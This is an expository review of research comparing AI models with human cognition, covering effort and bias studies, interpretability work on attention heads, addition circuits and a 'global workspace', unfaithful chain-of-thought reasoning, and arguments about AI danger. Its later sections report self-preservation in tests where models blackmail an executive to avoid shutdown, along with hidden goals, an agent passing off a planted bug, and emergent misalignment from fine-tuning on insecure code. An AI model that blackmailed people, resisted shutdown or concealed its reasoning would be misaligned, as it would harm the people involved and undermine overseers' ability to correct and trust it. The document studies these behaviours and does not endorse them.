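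Davidson had 1,854 people compare pairs of made-up social media posts and choose the one that more clearly broke a rule against hate speech. The posts differed in the slur they used, if any, and in details such as the topic, the replies and the number of likes. The choice is quick if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh the details. People took 31% longer over such pairs, and six reasoning models wrote 51% to 306% more text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning he could read in summary, mentioned replies and likes more often for these pairs.

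Unlike sums, these judgements have no correct answer for a training program to reward. The models still slowed down over the same dilemmas as people, which suggests that the resemblance in effort extends beyond problems with checkable answers. It also suggests that a model may share the bias that comes from judging a post by its slurs alone. A moderator who does this will be too harsh on someone who quotes a slur to complain about it, and too lenient on a vicious post that contains none.

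Studdiford and Lupyan's problems revealed another shared bias, the tendency to assume that an action has an effect. People and models rightly expect a spill if Ali bumps a table with a glass of water on it, but when he bumps a lamp instead, both tend to overlook the change and still expect a spill.

Davidson's results also show that averaging can greatly increase a correlation. For single decisions, the correlation between a person's time and a model's effort was only 0.15 to 0.19. When he grouped the pairs by the kinds of slur in them and averaged each group, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

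A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose the kind of case accounts for 4% of the variation in how long people take, and the other 96% comes from things the model can't know, such as who is tired and who reads slowly. Take a model whose effort follows the kind of case exactly. If each group contains n decisions, the correlation between its effort and the average human time is

r = √(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96/n)).

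For single decisions (n = 1), r is 0.2, and for averages of 100 decisions, it is 0.9. The increase comes from averaging, which removes most of the differences between people's decisions, and not from any change in how human the model is. Something similar probably helps to explain why de Varda and colleagues found 0.97 across tasks but 0.57 within them. A model can closely match the typical response to a type of problem and still predict poorly what any one person will do.

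### Thinking like a particular person

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can reason as a particular person would. They collected the papers of 217 AI researchers, on the theory that a paper's introduction reveals how its author approaches problems. For each researcher, they gave a model papers on earlier topics and asked it to reason about a newer topic as that researcher would. Copying a favourite method or phrase wouldn't be enough, because the topic had changed.

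Another language model, GPT-5-nano, marked the results from 1 to 5. One of its marks was for whether the model framed the problem from the researcher's usual starting point:

| What the model had to go on | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No papers | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| Another researcher's papers | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| The researcher's own earlier papers | 3.02 | 3.51 |
| The researcher's papers on the new topic | 3.55 | 4.07 |

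Reading a researcher's earlier work did not improve either model's performance, apart from slight gains on some measures, such as avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised. The models improved clearly only when they read papers on the new topic, whose content they could borrow. On this evidence, they were much better at reproducing what a researcher had said about a subject than any way of thinking particular to that researcher.

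The test has serious weaknesses. An introduction is a tidied account that its author writes after the work is done, and editors and co-authors may have shaped it. Even when the models received the researcher's real reasoning about the problem, they scored only 3.77 and 4.29 on this measure, so either they used it badly or GPT-5-nano grades harshly. Gu and colleagues would also need to know how well a close colleague of the researcher could do the same task, since people may not be good at imitating each other's thinking either.

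### Training for a human process

Rmus and colleagues call their comparison of people and AI agents a Process Turing Test because it is based on the steps taken in a task rather than the result. Their classifier could distinguish the 150 agent runs from the human ones by behaviour, even on tasks where agents and people had matching scores.

Its result of 0.88 on those tasks is an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the classifier, given one random human run and one random machine run, will rate the human run as more human. It would therefore get about 88 pairs in 100 right from behaviour, and about 55 in 100 from scores alone. The AUC doesn't measure how deep the difference between the groups goes, since a classifier might also separate teenagers from pensioners by their reactions, and both think like humans.

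The researchers then asked whether training could remove the difference, using three tasks that they could put into text. In one, the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks and gradually learns to avoid the two riskier ones. The researchers described each run by features such as how often the player repeats a choice or switches after a loss. They measured the gap between models and people in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people differ from one another.

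They fine-tuned some models to predict each human choice. With others they added a penalty for behaving unlike people over a whole run:

total = choice error + λ Σ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²,

where fₖ is the model's value for feature k, μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation among people, wₖ is the feature's weight, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the model has just drawn from the third deck and gives that deck a 30% chance of coming next, its value for repetition on that turn is 0.30. Training pushes the average of these values towards the human average.

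| Model | Gap from people | Runs that passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 20% or fewer |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 20% or fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 20% or fewer |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Fine-tuned on choices | 0.40 | 42% |
| Fine-tuned on choices and features | 0.22 | 66% |

Centaur was much closer to people than the leading models of 2025 were, although it is based on an older, weaker model. This partly answers its critics, since Centaur had learned to predict choices and also picked up some of the pattern across whole runs. The largest model with the extra penalty passed as human in 90.5% of its runs.

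However, when the researchers trained a model on one task and tested it on another, only 17% of runs passed as human after training on choices alone, and 20% after training on features as well. The models had learned how people behave in a particular card game, but not a general human approach that would carry over to other games. Centaur, with its 160 experiments, suggests that broader training helps, but Rmus and colleagues could test it on only three tasks. Da Pelo and colleagues would add that even a close match on many chosen features is still a match in behaviour.

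### Whether better models are more like people

As models improve, their answers must eventually become less like people's, at least where people make mistakes. Suppose people are right on 71% of a set of two-option questions, as they were about soup and paintings. A model that never makes a mistake gives the same answer as the average person on 71% of them. A model that is right 90% of the time can agree with people on 81% at most, and only if people also make all of its mistakes. A model that is right 71% of the time could agree with them every time. Models' answers therefore tend to become more like people's until the models are about as accurate as people, and less like them after that.

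Resemblance in effort doesn't follow such a simple rule, because a model can get everything right and still work longest on what people find hard. The larger GPT-OSS model reproduced people's trouble with carrying more closely than the smaller one did. But in Arthur's experiment, the smaller one matched people better than DeepSeek-R1, which is over thirty times its size, and size in general didn't predict how closely a model matched people. In the reading research that Davidson reviews, language models got better at predicting how long people spend on each word as they improved, but the largest ones departed from that trend.

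How closely a model's behaviour resembles people's seems to depend more on what developers train it for than on how capable it is. Centaur learned from human choices and came to behave more like people. Reasoning models learn from correct answers, so they keep a human pattern only where it helps or does no harm. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, but most developers still reward correct answers, so there is little reason to expect those models to have returned to human errors.

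On many tasks, it is well established that AI models' answers resemble those of the average person, but the evidence that they resemble a particular individual's answers is weak. The way models reach their answers also partly resembles human reasoning. The same problems are often hard for both, and both take some of the same shortcuts, but a close look at their behavior usually reveals differences. These findings don't settle whether models and people work alike internally. Examining that requires brain recordings and studies of models' internal circuits.

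On everyday reasoning, the models that did better than people also resembled people less. This pattern is uncomfortable for someone who worries about displacement. A supervisor who knows where human colleagues tend to make mistakes can use that knowledge to check a middling model's work, but it will be less reliable for checking a better model's.

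## Whether human-like answers come from human-like workings

Researchers can test whether a language model works like a brain by recording people's brain activity during a task, recording the model's internal activity on the same task, and measuring how closely the two match. They can also alter part of the model and see whether its answers change.

Part of a model can match the brain closely and contribute nothing to the model's answer, because a match is only a correlation. A car's speedometer needle tracks the speed of the wheels, but removing it doesn't slow the car. Researchers can test whether a part contributes by altering it, as when Studdiford and Lupyan switched off attention heads and made their models less like people. Since almost any damage can lower a model's scores, researchers also switch off the same number of parts at random for comparison.

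A brain and a model have no parts that correspond one to one, so researchers often compare patterns of similarity. Suppose two puzzles produce nearly the same brain activity and a third produces something very different. If part of the model also responds similarly to the first two and differently to the third, that part matches the brain on these puzzles, even though one signal is a voltage on the scalp and the other is a list of numbers.

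### Brain-like parts that do little of the work

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, used both methods on the same task. When a language model processes a token, each attention head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1, then passes on a blend of information from them:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where aᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is the information that the head takes from it. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one earlier word passes on information from that word alone. Llama 3.1 70B, the first of the 17 models in the study, has 5,120 heads.

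The task was to complete a pattern such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The human data came from *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In that study, 25 people solved such puzzles with icons while EEG electrodes recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. It found similarities between activity at the front of the brain and whole layers of some models. Pinier and colleagues wanted to know whether the individual heads most like the brain were also the ones that produced the answer.

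The researchers gave every attention head a brain score, which measured how closely its responses to eight kinds of pattern matched the human recordings. They also gave each head a causal score by scrambling the patterns in a prompt, restoring that head's activity from an intact prompt, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017 across the models.

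The researchers then removed heads in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing equally many heads at random:

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss, in percentage points | Share of all heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Highest causal score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Most like the brain recordings | 12.8 | 24.5% |

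The large loss in the top row is partly due to selection, because Pinier and colleagues chose those heads for their effect on the answer. Random removal is a fairer comparison for the brain-like heads, and removing the brain-like heads did more harm than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models. The brain-like heads therefore contribute something to the answer, but a researcher who used brain scores to look for the heads that matter most would mostly pick the wrong ones.

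Many of the brain-like heads put most of their weight on the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Pinier and colleagues call these novelty heads. Across all 17 models, the heads that best fitted this description tended to attend to the places where people looked. In five of the eight patterns, the odd symbol is also the answer, so it isn't clear whether people look at it because it is odd or because they need it. Llama 3.1 70B can evidently attend to the odd symbol without making much use of it. When the researchers removed 800 novelty heads, the model's accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%.

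This is strong evidence against treating a match with the brain as proof of a shared method, but it comes from a narrow test. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and the human data are a single average from electrodes over the front of the head. The signal reflects where people look and how hard they find the puzzle, as well as how they reason. Another brain signal might have picked out different attention heads.

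### Learning a game in a scanner

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a task closer to ordinary learning. They used recordings of 32 people who played simple video games inside a brain scanner. Nobody had told the players the rules, and coloured squares stood for the characters and objects, so players had to work out what each one did by trial and error. Eight reasoning models played the same games from text descriptions. Most of them needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, although people solved 75% of levels and the best model 65%. Programs that learn a game from scratch by trial and error needed many times more practice.

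For the brain comparison, the researchers showed the models what each player had seen at each moment and recorded the models' internal activity before they wrote anything. They then used this activity to predict blood flow in the players' brains. In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual blood flow was 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest models, compared with less than 0.015 for the best of the programs that learned from scratch.

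Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. Brain scans are noisy, and Botos and colleagues note that studies of people listening to stories find correlations of a similar size. An untrained copy of a model did far worse than the trained one, so the match depends on something the model learned.

The predictions of brain activity came from the models' representations of the current state of the game. Cutting the record of earlier moves to a tenth of its length or adding hints about how such games work hardly affected the predictions, but shuffling the order of the moments made them much worse. The experiment can't show whether the models plan as people do, because the researchers took their measurements before any written reasoning began. A model that learns more like people also doesn't necessarily predict their brain activity better. DeepSeek V4-Pro learned most like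 people, but a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, predicted their brain activity best.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Studying the model directly can reveal more about its method. The two routes by which Anthropic's model adds 36 and 59 appear in detail in Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. Its individual neurons each respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate them with "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer:

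1. On the rough route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The exact route works like a memorised addition table for single digits, which many people also have, but no part of it carries a 1 into the tens column. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in the conversation where the model claimed to have carried the 1, and found the same two routes.

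Because the features belong to an imitation of the model, a traced route is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on the model itself. In one test, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The answer was 1995, because the journal's year is 1959 plus the volume number. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active there too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

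Other models add in unfamiliar ways too. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a spiral and add by turning one number's position by the amount of the other. This is a little like moving a clock hand on a dial with ten marks, where going 6 marks from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes an addition circuit that uses several such dials at once, each with a different number of marks.

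All of this is compatible with Hu and Wang's finding that reasoning models write more when a sum involves a carry. Those models worked through the sum in text, where they could follow the schoolbook method, whereas Haiku answered at once.

Some of Haiku's internal steps resemble the ones a person might take. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it first activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. Haiku also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside these two steps. The researchers get satisfying insight from tracing only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published successful cases, so nobody knows how typical either example is.

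### What people can report about themselves

People misreport their own thinking too. In an experiment on choice blindness, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photo. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares such invented explanations with the model's account of how it added.

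They add that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step reasoning. Someone who adds on paper and says they carried a 1 is almost certainly right, because they wrote it down, but people can't say how they recognise a friend's face. Haiku's addition is more like recognising a face, since it happens in a single pass without written steps. Its false account therefore doesn't make it less human-like, but it shows that a model's description of the schoolbook method is poor evidence that the model used that method.

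### Something like a workspace

A reader's brain controls breathing and turns marks on a page into words without the reader noticing, but the reader can describe a plan to go shopping, change it and reason about it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses these examples to introduce global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work separately. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it, and that is the information people are aware of and can report.

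Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models. They began by finding the internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a given word, either now or later. For each layer of the model, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer,

where h_layer is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts to pick out what the model is generally ready to say, whatever the context. They call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

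The J-space often contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" before it answered 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, when they swapped the unspoken step for a random alternative, the model gave the answer that fit the alternative 70% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, then 42, then 49 became prominent in successive layers. A person would work through the calculation in much the same order.

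One experiment separated reasoning from routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, so it must have had another representation of the language that the swap didn't change.

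Because the researchers had selected the J-space for its effect on what the model says, changing it might be expected to alter the answers. To address this, they found representations of the unspoken steps in a different way and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, although that part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from entering the J-space.

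They also trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write about ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on its progress after an agent had planted a software bug and passed it off as a discovery. Training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers suppressed the ethical terms that training had added to the J-space, the score rose to 0.22. The terms the model was ready to say evidently influenced its behaviour.

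Gurnee and colleagues limit their claim to how the models use information and take no position on whether the models have experiences. They also don't claim to have found the whole structure that the theory describes in the brain. Brain activity can circulate and sustain a thought for some time, while a language model's activity passes through its layers once for each token. However, the model can access any earlier part of the conversation, whereas people's working memory fades within seconds. The method can name only concepts that fit into a single token, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate to one another.

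Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark, although they have an interest in the theory's success. They estimate that the J-space holds about six ideas at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Outside checks matter because Anthropic invited their commentary and was studying its own models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an openly available model.

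This is some of the best evidence so far that a language model's internal organisation resembles a mind's, but two systems can be organised alike and still calculate differently. Dehaene and Naccache think the workspace emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. If so, it may have emerged more because brains and language models face the same problem than because the model copied human thought.

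### Why readable reasoning can mislead

A reasoning model's chain of thought isn't always an accurate record of how it reached its answer. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which some models justified answers that a bias had already determined, or left out what had influenced them. For example, if a user mentions that their professor favours option B, a model might choose B for that reason and then write an argument that never mentions the professor. In some cases, researchers could also find information about the answer in the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning.

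The written steps can help a model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active parts of the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at school mathematics problems if it had to answer directly, but its performance fell much less if it could write out its working. The text was apparently storing results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. The written steps can still leave out much of the process that produced the answer.

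A model's written reasoning can also fail to predict what it does. In the video games, some of the Qwen models worked out a shorter route to a win in their written reasoning, then repeated the longer route that had worked before. This was less common in the larger Qwen models and rare in the DeepSeek models.

A model's text can also hide a conflict. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had earlier rejected. In 88% of cases, it went on to argue for that option, while the word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space. The researchers interpret this as an objection that the model didn't express, though they didn't show that it affected anything the model wrote.

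Readable reasoning easily misleads people because they tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense and leads to the right answer. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 does both. People have some idea of when to doubt another person's explanation, because they have similar minds and a lifetime of dealing with other people. That experience helps much less with a language model, whose explanations sound familiar even when it uses an unfamiliar method.

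The misunderstanding matters most when someone tries to predict or correct a mistake. Suppose Haiku's rough route had produced 89 instead of 92. Haiku would then answer 85, the closest number ending in 5, which is also what a person gets by forgetting to carry the 1. A teacher who believed the model's explanation would remind it to carry, although the error was in its estimate.

Tools for looking inside a model can create the same false confidence, because they present their results in familiar words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" reads like a train of thought, but the reader has supplied the links between the words. Swapping "spider" for "ant" is better evidence, because it tests one of those links. Gurnee and colleagues think monitoring the J-space could help reveal a model's hidden plans, but they don't claim it would reveal all of them. A harmful behavior that training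 had made routine might bypass the J-space, as the model's fluent Spanish did.

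## Whether thinking like a human makes an AI more or less dangerous

A system's reasoning can look human without revealing its goal. A skilled fraudster works through a set of accounts much as an honest auditor does, but with a different aim. Dogs show fear, affection and loyalty that people recognise, but they can't follow accounts. Human reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee decent motives, and some human-like motives don't require it. A machine's motive can simply be the goal its actions reliably work towards, whether or not it feels anything.

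Language models blur the distinction between human reasoning and human motives because they learn about both from the same text. A model that can continue a murderer's confession must have learned something about how the murderer reasons. People disagree about whether it also picks up motives and, if so, whose. Some think the mind behind the human-sounding text is very unlike ours. Others think a model that resembles humans will share their decency, which would make it safer, and still others think it will share their self-preservation, deceit and love of power.

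### An alien behind the text

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI's mind would be alien. Developers adjust a model's internal numbers until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different actions once the system has options it lacked there.

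Yudkowsky and Soares draw part of their evidence from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food by making sweetness pleasant. Once people knew enough chemistry, they invented sucralose, which satisfies the liking for sweetness but provides almost none of the energy that selection had favoured. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent machine to end up pursuing something equally unintended, and to wipe out humanity as a side effect of using the planet's resources for it.

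On this view, an AI's friendly text doesn't show that the AI is safe. It can learn to write such text without being friendly, just as an actress can learn to play a drunk without getting drunk, and more convincing text shows only that it has become better at imitation.

The sucralose example is better evidence that training is imprecise than that imprecision is fatal. People who like sweetness still mostly eat enough real food. Developers can also test a model and retrain it to correct problems, which evolution had no way to do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would push its goals to extremes, where small differences in goals lead to large differences in outcomes, and that developers might not get a second try.

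In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the alien mind by its popular nickname, the shoggoth, after a shapeless monster from horror fiction that cartoonists draw holding up a smiling mask. They accept that agents needn't have human characters, since programs that learned chess and Go without seeing a human game pursue victory very effectively. But they find little sign of such an agent in today's language models. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, which would have given an alien mind a chance to reveal its own purposes. The model treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

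Another of their experiments is harder to explain. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them, and they ended the message just before the result. The model tends to prefer one of the tasks, such as a sum about dice, and avoid the other, such as planning to poison a city's water. When the model continued the message, the coin selected the dice task 88% of the time and the other task 1% of the time. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the message, but the same model before its chat training usually gave both results about equal odds.

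The assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking, since the words belonged to the user. The model may have preferences beyond those of the character it plays, or the character's preferences may influence everything the model writes.

Yudkowsky and Soares's view would become less plausible if far more powerful models kept behaving as developers had trained them to, even with new options and a real chance to act unobserved. Good behaviour in today's tests is weaker evidence against the view, because a system with other goals might behave well while it was weak. This makes the view hard to refute before AI is powerful enough to pose the danger they warn about.

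### Building in compassion

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, also thinks decent motives won't appear by themselves, but he hopes engineers can copy them from the brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, mainly the cortex, builds an understanding of the world during a person's life. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, including hunger and the roots of compassion.

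Engineers could copy the brain's learning part without its steering part. Byrnes compares the result to a high-functioning sociopath, who understands people well but doesn't care about them. He therefore wants scientists to work out how the brain produces social instincts, so that engineers can build something similar into a machine's rewards and might include compassion but leave out envy.

One argument for the plan is that billions of people already have these instincts, and most of them treat others tolerably well. However, nobody knows in enough detail how the brain produces the instincts. They also develop during childhood among people of similar strength, whereas a machine might copy itself or outthink everyone it met. People with ordinary instincts have owned slaves, so compassion can fail badly when one group has power over another.

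Byrnes is writing about future systems that learn as brains do, not language models, and nobody has built one with social instincts. If someone built one and it exploited people as readily as a system without those instincts, his hope would prove unfounded. The instincts would be unnecessary if a brain-like system turned out to be kind without them.

### A character learned from text

Marks and colleagues think language models may already have acquired human-like motives, the way an author acquires the motives of a character. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model must track what each of them knows and wants. It learns from its training text to simulate a huge range of such characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots.

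According to the persona selection model, later training mostly refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. People can then predict what the system will do by asking what sort of character the Assistant is. Developers should ask what kind of person would give the answers they reward.

A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but praise for playing a bully in the school play teaches the child to act. Similarly, if a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential, training it to claim it has none would reward a lie and could make the Assistant more dishonest in general. Training it to decline to reveal them wouldn't carry that risk.

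The best evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other things, including what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

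Bayes' theorem shows how this could happen. Suppose the model begins with a 98% expectation that the assistant is an honest programmer and a 2% expectation that he is malicious. An honest programmer supplies secretly flawed code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 60% of the time. After one flawed example, the chance that he is malicious is

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 55%.

After two examples, the chance is almost 99%. If the user asks for flawed code, both programmers would supply it, so the example doesn't help tell them apart and the chance stays at 2%.

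GPT-4o gave hostile answers only about a fifth of the time, although a perfect reasoner would have been certain of malice long before example 6,000. The examples may fit careless characters as well as malicious ones, or training may follow a cruder rule than Bayes' theorem. Marks and colleagues think the strict comparison with Bayesian reasoning goes too far.

The effect extends beyond bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use outdated names for birds. It began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by giving the number of American states as 38. Researchers have also found an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters, which suggests that training on flawed code brought out a type of person the model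 had already learned to represent.

Human-like thinking in an AI is partly reassuring. If dangerous behaviour comes from familiar traits such as resentment or ambition, people know what to look for, and researchers can search for it inside the model. But Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could deceive users without playing a deceitful character. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would honestly deny knowing about the Games, so a search for lying would find nothing, but users would still be misled about what the model knows.

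They expect that much heavier training by trial and error could also produce goals that belong to no character. A commenter in *The persona selection model*, a LessWrong discussion of their work, instead predicts that such training will distort the existing character rather than select a new one. In either case, knowledge of human characters would become a less reliable guide to the AI's behavior.

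Behaviour that no human or fictional character would show counts against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues discuss several candidates, including a model that said 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then corrected itself. They attribute this to the model's limits as an author, since a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too. This explanation is reasonable for now, but it should apply less as models improve, and it would be hard to defend if very capable models still behaved this way.

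### Blackmail in a test

A model that learns from human characters can learn from the bad ones. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email with the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair.

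Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, and they put information about the affair where the model was bound to find it. Real workplaces rarely combine these conditions, so the percentages don't measure how often an AI would blackmail someone at work. They show that the models would do it under strong pressure without being told to.

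A model might also have recognised the scenario as a thriller plot and played its part. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that it misbehaved only because it knew nothing was at stake, although a model playing a character in a thriller might also write that the situation was real, because the character would believe so. The Next Web (2026) points out that the harm is the same even if the AI was only playing a part.

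An AI could also develop self-preservation without copying people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which would have reason to avoid being switched off because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money, access and secrecy are useful for many goals too. In its written reasoning during the blackmail test, Claude argued that decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests, which fits this explanation.

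Testing whether AI picks up human faults by learning to think like people requires a comparison with systems that never learned from human text. If those systems resisted shutdown and deceived people just as often, the faults would come from pursuing goals and not from people. If they did so much less often, human text would be a likely source.

### Stories about hostile machines

Science fiction is full of AI systems that lie to their makers and refuse to be switched off. A model that learns partly from these stories how an AI behaves might imitate them. Marks and colleagues give an example in which they began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it must not reveal its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Claude's training is very unlikely to have rewarded it for wanting paperclips.

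Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about Claude's blackmail threats, which it traced to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the statement. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when Claude had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

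They then generated new text, including stories in which AI characters behave well, and trained models on it before the usual chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail. With a large collection of stories and of documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

This shows that training on stories about good AI can improve a model, but not that training on stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones. In a more direct experiment, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with different amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. More text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, and more text about good behaviour lowered their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards,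 so the size of the effect may differ in leading models.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of correcting Claude Sonnet 4 after its initial training. They averaged its results over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Millions of tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
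| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the AI only helped a user think through a hard choice and faced no temptation itself, yet the model that learned from them behaved better when it was tempted. Learning isolated rules about advice would be unlikely to have this effect. We would expect a character who gives honest advice to act honestly too, so the result favours the persona selection model.

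Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the training improved only the mask. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement survived a further round of trial-and-error training, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would be to reward a result the model could reach most easily by cheating, and check whether the good character survived. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it would survive such a test.

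### Conscience and obedience in later models

According to The Next Web, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the evaluation, which makes their scores less impressive. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike those in its training.

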